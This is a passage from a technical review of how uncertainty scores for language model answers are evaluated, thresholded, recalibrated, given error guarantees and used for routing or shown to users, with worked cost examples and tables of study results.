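Tasks with exact answers avoid label noise, but they lack much of what makes prose hard to score. Each SALT answer has only one correct wording, so alternative wordings don't distort its token probabilities as they do in prose. Token-probability scores may therefore have a smaller advantage over self-report in open text, or none.

The errors also differ, because SALT mostly tests whether a model can carry out a procedure without slips, while a biography tests what it knows. What belongs in a SALT answer is fixed in advance, so the problem of true facts that appear in only some samples doesn't arise. Some SALT answers are also fairly short. A matrix product has about three entries on average, compared with the 22 to 24 claims in one of Bouchard and colleagues' biographies.

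Amit and colleagues checked how far their results carry over to other benchmarks. Their ranking of models by accuracy correlated at 0.84 with results on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, and at 0.85 with results on a set of graduate-level science questions. Their ranking of uncertainty scores for lines correlated at up to 0.68 for AUROC and 0.74 for ECE with results on AIME, a mathematics competition, but agreed only weakly with results on MMLU-Pro. If the best score for SALT is not the best for multiple-choice questions about general knowledge, there is little reason to expect it to be the best for essays.

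Chen and colleagues argue that every method should pass tests with exact answers before anyone applies it to open-ended text. Such tests would catch scores that do well because the judge grading the answers is lenient. But the requirement is too strict, because a method that compares meanings has little meaning to compare in a string of DNA, yet could still find invented facts in a biography. Someone building a score for prose would do best to test it on both exact tasks and a few hundred hand-labelled claims from the intended task.

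### Reading a published comparison

1. Find out what produced the labels. If it was a model, look for a check against people on the same kind of question, and make sure that the judge is not also part of the score.
2. Look for answer length among the methods. If it does nearly as well as the proposed score, the labels may favour short answers.
3. See whether the order of the methods survives a second judge or a different cut-off. With a single judge, treat a difference of a few hundredths in AUROC as a tie.
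4. Never accept ECE alone. Compare it with the accuracy and the AUROC, and look at a plot of how often each confidence value occurs.
5. For long answers, check whether the AUROC compares parts of the same answer or pools many answers.
6. If two models or prompts produced different answers, compare how many confident errors each leaves as well as the AUROC.
7. Check whether the researchers chose the temperature, the number of samples or the calibration mapping on the test questions. Chen and colleagues suggest reporting performance over a whole range of settings, which shows how much depends on that choice.

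## Setting a threshold and using the score

To use a score, a developer has to choose how doubtful an answer must be before the program acts on it, and what the program then does. It can withhold the answer, attach a warning, run a search, or pass the question to a person or a stronger model. Withholding loses some good answers. A human check keeps them but takes time. A search helps only if the fact can be found, and a stronger model helps only if it is more likely to answer correctly than the first one.

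### Weighing the two mistakes

Suppose a developer labels 1,000 typical answers, finds that 800 are correct, and scores each one by how often the model gives the same answer in ten samples. The developer assigns a loss of 10 to a wrong answer that reaches the user, 4 to a correct answer that is withheld, and 1 to a human check. The program flags any answer that scores below a threshold.

| Agreement needed to avoid a flag | Errors caught (of 200) | Good answers flagged (of 800) | Error rate of unflagged answers | Cost if flagged answers are withheld | Cost if a person checks them |
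|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 20% | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 5 of 10 | 70 | 40 | 14.6% | 1,460 | 1,410 |
| 8 of 10 | 120 | 120 | 10.5% | 1,280 | 1,040 |
| 10 of 10 | 150 | 280 | 8.8% | 1,620 | 930 |
| Flag everything | 200 | 800 | – | 3,200 | 1,000 |

The best threshold for withholding answers is 8 of 10, which blocks 120 errors but also 120 good answers. The best threshold for human checking is 10 of 10, assuming that the person corrects every error. The choice of threshold therefore depends on the action as well as on the score.

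With a calibrated probability *p* that the answer is right, the developer can calculate the threshold directly. If *E* is the cost of an error, *G* the cost of losing a good answer and *R* the cost of a check, the program should

$$\text{withhold if } p<\frac{E}{E+G},\qquad \text{check if } p<1-\frac{R}{E}$$

These thresholds are 0.71 and 0.90 here. When 8 or 9 samples agree, the answer is right 84% of the time, so it is worth checking rather than withholding.

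The precision of the estimates depends on the number of errors in the labelled set. A catch rate of 60% has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points with 200 errors and 7 points with 50. A more accurate model makes fewer errors, so it needs a larger labelled set to reach the same precision.

Using a default threshold can be less accurate than ignoring the score. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* tested a score that predicts whether a larger model would correct a small model's answer. With a threshold of 0.5, the prediction was right for 73% of questions, whereas always predicting "no" would have been right for 80%.

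### Turning a score into a probability

Post-hoc recalibration fits a mapping from the score to the chance of being right, without changing the model. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve to labelled answers:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(as+b)}}$$

Here *s* is the score, and the program chooses *a* and *b* to make the observed labels as probable as possible. Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower chance of being right. It sorts the answers by score and merges neighbouring groups until accuracy never falls as the score rises. For the four bands of agreement in the example, it would give 36%, 62%, 84% and 91%. Neither method can fix a poor ranking, because both keep the answers in the same order, apart from the ties that isotonic regression creates.

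In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) tested these methods on mathematics problems with five open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Both methods generally reduced calibration error on the dataset that supplied the labels, and isotonic regression often needed only 50 examples. However, the mappings transferred unevenly, so one fitted on dataset A might work on dataset B even if one fitted on B failed on A.

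A large drop in ECE can make recalibration look better than it is. Zhao and colleagues applied Platt scaling to the stated confidence of Llama-3.2-3B on PopQA, and ECE fell from 0.568 to 0.008. But ECE can also be near zero when every answer gets the same confidence, and they fitted and tested the mapping on separate halves of the same dataset. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) also reports that calibration held on a test set, but limits that expectation to new data from the same distribution.

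### When the questions change

Bakman and colleagues measured what happens to a threshold when the questions change. They set thresholds for 19 scores on 500 labelled questions, then applied them to 1,000 others, using Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini. Recall here means the share of wrong answers that a threshold catches. For each target recall *r*\*, they found the threshold that reached it on the first set and measured the recall *r* that it achieved on the second. Average recall error is the average gap:

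$$\text{ARE}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|r_i^*-r_i|$$

The targets ran from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.001. An error of 0 is perfect, and the worst possible error is 0.5, which occurs if the thresholds all catch nothing or all catch everything.

The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA, with thresholds set on three different sources.

| Score | Trivia | Search queries | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
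| Semantic entropy | 0.035 | 0.065 | 0.073 |
| Length-normalised log-probability | 0.030 | 0.093 | 0.103 |
| Deg | 0.041 | 0.033 | 0.169 |
| P(True) | 0.035 | 0.087 | 0.255 |
| Verbalised confidence | 0.172 | 0.182 | 0.280 |

P(True) and semantic entropy are equally reliable when both sets contain trivia, so a test on matching data would not reveal the difference between them. An error of 0.255 means that a threshold meant to catch 80% of wrong answers might catch only about 55%. The error can be in either direction, so the threshold might instead catch nearly all wrong answers and flag far more good ones than planned.

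Verbalised confidence does badly even when the questions don't change, probably because the model outputs so few different values. If 60% of the wrong answers have a confidence of exactly 90%, any threshold flags either all of them or none.

The pattern was weaker for GPT-4o-mini. Semantic entropy had a slightly lower error with thresholds from mathematics (0.045) than from trivia (0.060), while the error for P(True) rose from 0.123 to 0.200. LARS, a small model trained to predict correctness from token probabilities, had the largest error in either direction, 0.395, when the researchers moved its threshold from trivia to mathematics, even though its training data included both. Semantic entropy, the token-weighting score MARS and two versions of a graph measure called eccentricity stayed below 0.10 in every test.

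### Typos, chat history and prompts that urge confidence

Bakman and colleagues also tested how changing the prompts affected ranking. Inserting, deleting, replacing or swapping one or two characters made little difference to most scores. Adding three earlier questions and answers also did little harm, whether or not they were the same type as the new question. For GPT-4o-mini on mathematics, similar earlier questions even improved the scores based on token probabilities.

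Prompts that urged confidence weakened the scores more. Scores based on agreement among samples held up better than the others, while those based on token probabilities suffered most with GPT-4o-mini. The Llama-3-8B prompt said to avoid hesitation and answer with conviction. The GPT-4o-mini prompt came from an automated search for wording that would weaken three of the scores, so that model's results show the effect of a deliberate attack. Even so, a developer who adds "be confident" to a system prompt should test the score again. These experiments measured PRR, so they do not show how far a threshold would move.

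### Combining scores

The researchers then combined all the scores available for each model, using 100 labelled answers to put them on a common scale. The table shows PRR.

| Combination | Trivia, Llama | Trivia, GPT | Mathematics, Llama | Mathematics, GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single score | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Average of the raw scores | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Average after standardising each score | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
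| Weighted sum after isotonic regression | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

Raw scores combine badly because their ranges differ. Standardising each score (subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation) puts them on the same scale, but a plain average of the standardised scores beat the best single score in only one of the four tests. The weighted sum, with weights fitted to the 100 labels, matched or beat the best single score in all four. A decision tree trained on the same labels reached only 0.43 to 0.47. Calculating every score for every answer would take a lot of compute, so a developer would more likely combine two or three that use different information, such as a log-probability and answer frequency.

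### A threshold with a guarantee

In the worked example, requiring 5 samples to agree left an error rate of 14.6% among the unflagged answers. A developer with a limit of 15% might accept that threshold, but the true rate could easily be higher. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, allow for this uncertainty with a procedure called CIC:

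1. Choose a maximum error rate *α*, an acceptable chance *δ* that the procedure fails, and *K* candidate thresholds. Fix all of these before looking at the labels.
2. For each threshold, count the accepted answers *n* and the errors *k* among them.
3. Find the upper bound *u* on the true error rate, which is the rate at which *k* or fewer errors would have a probability of only *δ*/*K*.
4. Use the threshold that accepts the most answers while keeping *u* at or below *α*. If there is none, report that the target is unattainable.

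With *δ* = 0.05 and the three thresholds in the example, the bounds are 17.3% for 5 of 10, 13.1% for 8 of 10 and 11.6% for full agreement. For a limit of 15%, the procedure therefore chooses 8 of 10. A limit of 10% cannot be met with 1,000 labels, although about 5,000 might be enough if the observed rates stayed the same. A limit of 5% would need a better score or a better model.

With probability at least 1 − *δ*, the procedure either reports failure or returns a threshold whose true error rate is at most *α*. This guarantee holds even if the score is uncalibrated, but a poor score means that the system answers fewer questions.

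Dong and Shinnou tested the procedure with semantic entropy on TriviaQA, dividing the data into calibration and test halves 100 times. With the error limit set at 10%, the average error rate among accepted answers was 8.6% to 9.2%, depending on the model. Qwen2.5-3B answered 52% of the questions, while Qwen2.5-14B answered almost all of them because its overall error rate was already 8.8%. With a limit of 5%, the procedure found no valid threshold for Qwen2.5-3B in 34 of the 100 divisions, and in the other 66 the model answered only 24% of the questions.

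The experiments depart from the theorem by trying every observed score as a threshold and using *δ* instead of *δ*/*K*. Dong and Shinnou justify this by fixed-sequence testing, which goes from the strictest threshold to the loosest and stops at the first failure, but the printed algorithm continues after a failure. Anyone who needs the guarantee is better off using the version with fixed candidates.

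The guarantee also applies only to correctness as the labels define it. Dong and Shinnou counted a TriviaQA answer as correct if its sentence similarity to the reference reached 0.6. Hoche and colleagues tested embeddings and found that texts that contradict each other on the key fact can have a similarity far above 0.6.

Conformal risk control, which *Pause and Reflect* (2026) applies to reasoning models, limits the share of all questions that receive a confident wrong answer, not the share of shown answers that are wrong. In its standard form, it adds one to both the number of wrong answers shown and the number of labelled questions, then accepts a threshold if the first total divided by the second is at most *α*. At 8 of 10 in the example, this is 81/1,001, or 8.1%, so the threshold meets a limit of 10% although 10.5% of the answers shown are wrong. The gap can be much larger if a system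 answers few questions. If it answers only 20% of questions and 5% of all questions get a wrong answer, a quarter of its answers are wrong. A system that never answers also satisfies the guarantee.

### Why the guarantee needs similar data

Both guarantees assume that the calibration and deployment examples are exchangeable, which means that they could be shuffled together without changing any probabilities. In the example, 91% of the answers with full agreement are right. If users ask about subjects on which the model repeats misconceptions, that share might be 75%. The scores could look the same as before, so the program could not detect from them that its threshold had failed. Changing the model, the system prompt or the sampling temperature can also break the assumption.

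*From Calibration to Collaboration* (Devic, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 40 papers on uncertainty methods for language models. Of the 19 that fitted parameters to labelled data, only 10 discussed and tested a change in the type of question.

Giving more weight to calibration questions that resemble the deployed ones can partly fix this. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses prompt embeddings to train a classifier that distinguishes the two sets. If the sets are the same size, a calibration question that the classifier gives an 80% chance of belonging to the deployment set gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4, and one with a 20% chance gets 0.25. This needs deployment prompts but no labels for them. On MMLU, it made the guarantee more reliable when the subject changed, though the test used sets of multiple-choice options,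 not a threshold for free text. Reweighting can't help if the calibration data contains nothing like the new questions, or if the same kind of question now produces more errors at the same score. Detecting such a rise in errors requires labelling a regular sample of deployed answers, including some that the program did not flag.

### Passing questions to a stronger model

A router sends a question to a small model first and calls a large one if the small model's answer looks doubtful. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* tested semantic entropy for this purpose with Gemma-3 models of 1 and 12 billion parameters. It found an AUROC of 0.871 for the small model's errors on GSM8K, and 0.830 and 0.867 in two runs on artificial arithmetic problems with Gemma-3 models. The arithmetic results turned out to be worthless for routing. Five checks separate the two cases:

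1. **Compare the score with visible difficulty.** On the arithmetic problems, multiplying the number of digits by the number of operations gave AUROCs of 0.839 and 0.830 without any model call. On GSM8K, the number of calculation steps in the reference solution reached only 0.649.
2. **Test the decision itself.** Calling the large model helps only if the small one is wrong and the large one is right. Semantic entropy's AUROC for that outcome on GSM8K was 0.734, well below the 0.871 for finding errors.
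3. **Calculate the most that any router could gain.** A perfect router beats always calling the large model only on questions that the small model alone gets right. These made up 2% of the arithmetic problems and 9% of GSM8K.
4. **Compare with random choices at the same rate.** Sending 56% of GSM8K questions to the large model gave an accuracy of 52.8% with semantic entropy and 43.5% at random. Always using the large model gave 48.4%.
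5. **Count every call.** If the small model generates *k* samples, the router escalates a share *r* of the questions, and a large-model call costs *γ* times a small one, routing saves money only if

$$k+r\gamma<\gamma,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \gamma>\frac{k}{1-r}$$

With ten samples and *r* = 0.56, the large model would have to cost 23 times as much as the small one for routing to break even. Parameter counts suggest it costs about 12 times as much, so routing costs 16.7 units per question, while always calling the large model costs 12. Using five samples lowered the cost of routing to 11.6 units, a small saving, with an accuracy of 52.0%. Actual prices may not follow parameter counts.

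A stronger model can also be the wrong remedy. In a pilot test on PopQA, a set of questions about obscure people and things, both models got 72% of the questions wrong. A search would be more useful there because neither model can supply the facts.

### Whether people decide better when shown confidence

Showing users a confidence score leaves the decision to them, and the evidence that this helps is weak. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw a score for the whole answer, scores for the steps of the argument, or highlighting on uncertain words.

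| Display | Accuracy | Agreement with the AI | Answers for which people clicked a source link |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.7% | 67.4% | 55.7% |
| Whole answer | 61.7% | 65.7% | No significant change |
| Steps of the argument | 64.6% | 66.9% | 31.8% |
| Individual words | 64.8% | 73.0% | No significant change |

None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant. Highlighted words made people agree with the AI more often, and scores for individual steps made them check sources less. The researchers did not select the scores for quality, and they note that such scores are often overconfident. The results therefore apply to displays of typical scores and may not hold for good ones.

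*Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024) reports a preliminary study in which 181 people took a multiple-choice test with Mistral 7B's help. Participants followed informative confidence scores and mostly ignored random ones. The informative scores mainly helped the weakest participants and had less effect on average accuracy. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) warns that uncertainty cues can make people distrust a model's advice in general, even when it is right.

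Good calibration may not be enough to help users. Devic and colleagues found few studies with human users of language models, and they cite work on other prediction systems in which people did better with uncalibrated advice. A developer who plans to display confidence should test the same answers with and without it, and measure separately how often users accept wrong answers and reject right ones.

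### Choosing a method

The table gives a suggested starting point for each situation. The scores can rank answers for review without new labels unless the table lists labels as a requirement. Setting a threshold to meet a target error rate always requires labelled answers from the intended use. After a long response, P(True) takes less computation if the program appends the true-or-false question to the existing text instead of using a fresh prompt. Ma and colleagues found that this cut the extra tokens processed by 88%, with similar calibration.

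| Access | Output | Budget per answer | Labels available | Method to try first | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | Short | One or two calls | 50 or more | Verbalised confidence, recalibrated | Too few distinct values |
| Text only | Short | 5 to 10 samples | None for ranking | Answer frequency or Deg | Errors that recur in every sample |
| Token probabilities | Short | One call | None for ranking | Sequence log-probability | Varied wording; little spread after later training |
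| Token probabilities | Short | One extra token | 50 or more | P(True), recalibrated | Threshold fails on new types of question |
| Token probabilities | Short | 5 to 10 samples | 100 or more | Weighted sum of two or three scores | Weights fitted to the wrong questions |
| Hidden states | Short | One pass | None for correctness | Probe trained to predict semantic entropy | Less accurate than sampling |
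| Hidden states of a second model | Short | One extra pass | Hundreds or more | Probe trained on correctness | Poor transfer to new tasks |
| Text only | Long | About 6 generations plus entailment checks | None for ranking | Support for each claim among sampled answers | True details that other samples omit |
| Text only | Long, high stakes | Hundreds of short calls | None for ranking | Several questions about each claim | Badly written questions |
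| Model can be trained | Short or long | Almost no extra cost after training | Thousands, or an automatic checker | Training to state confidence | Worse calibration on unfamiliar tasks |
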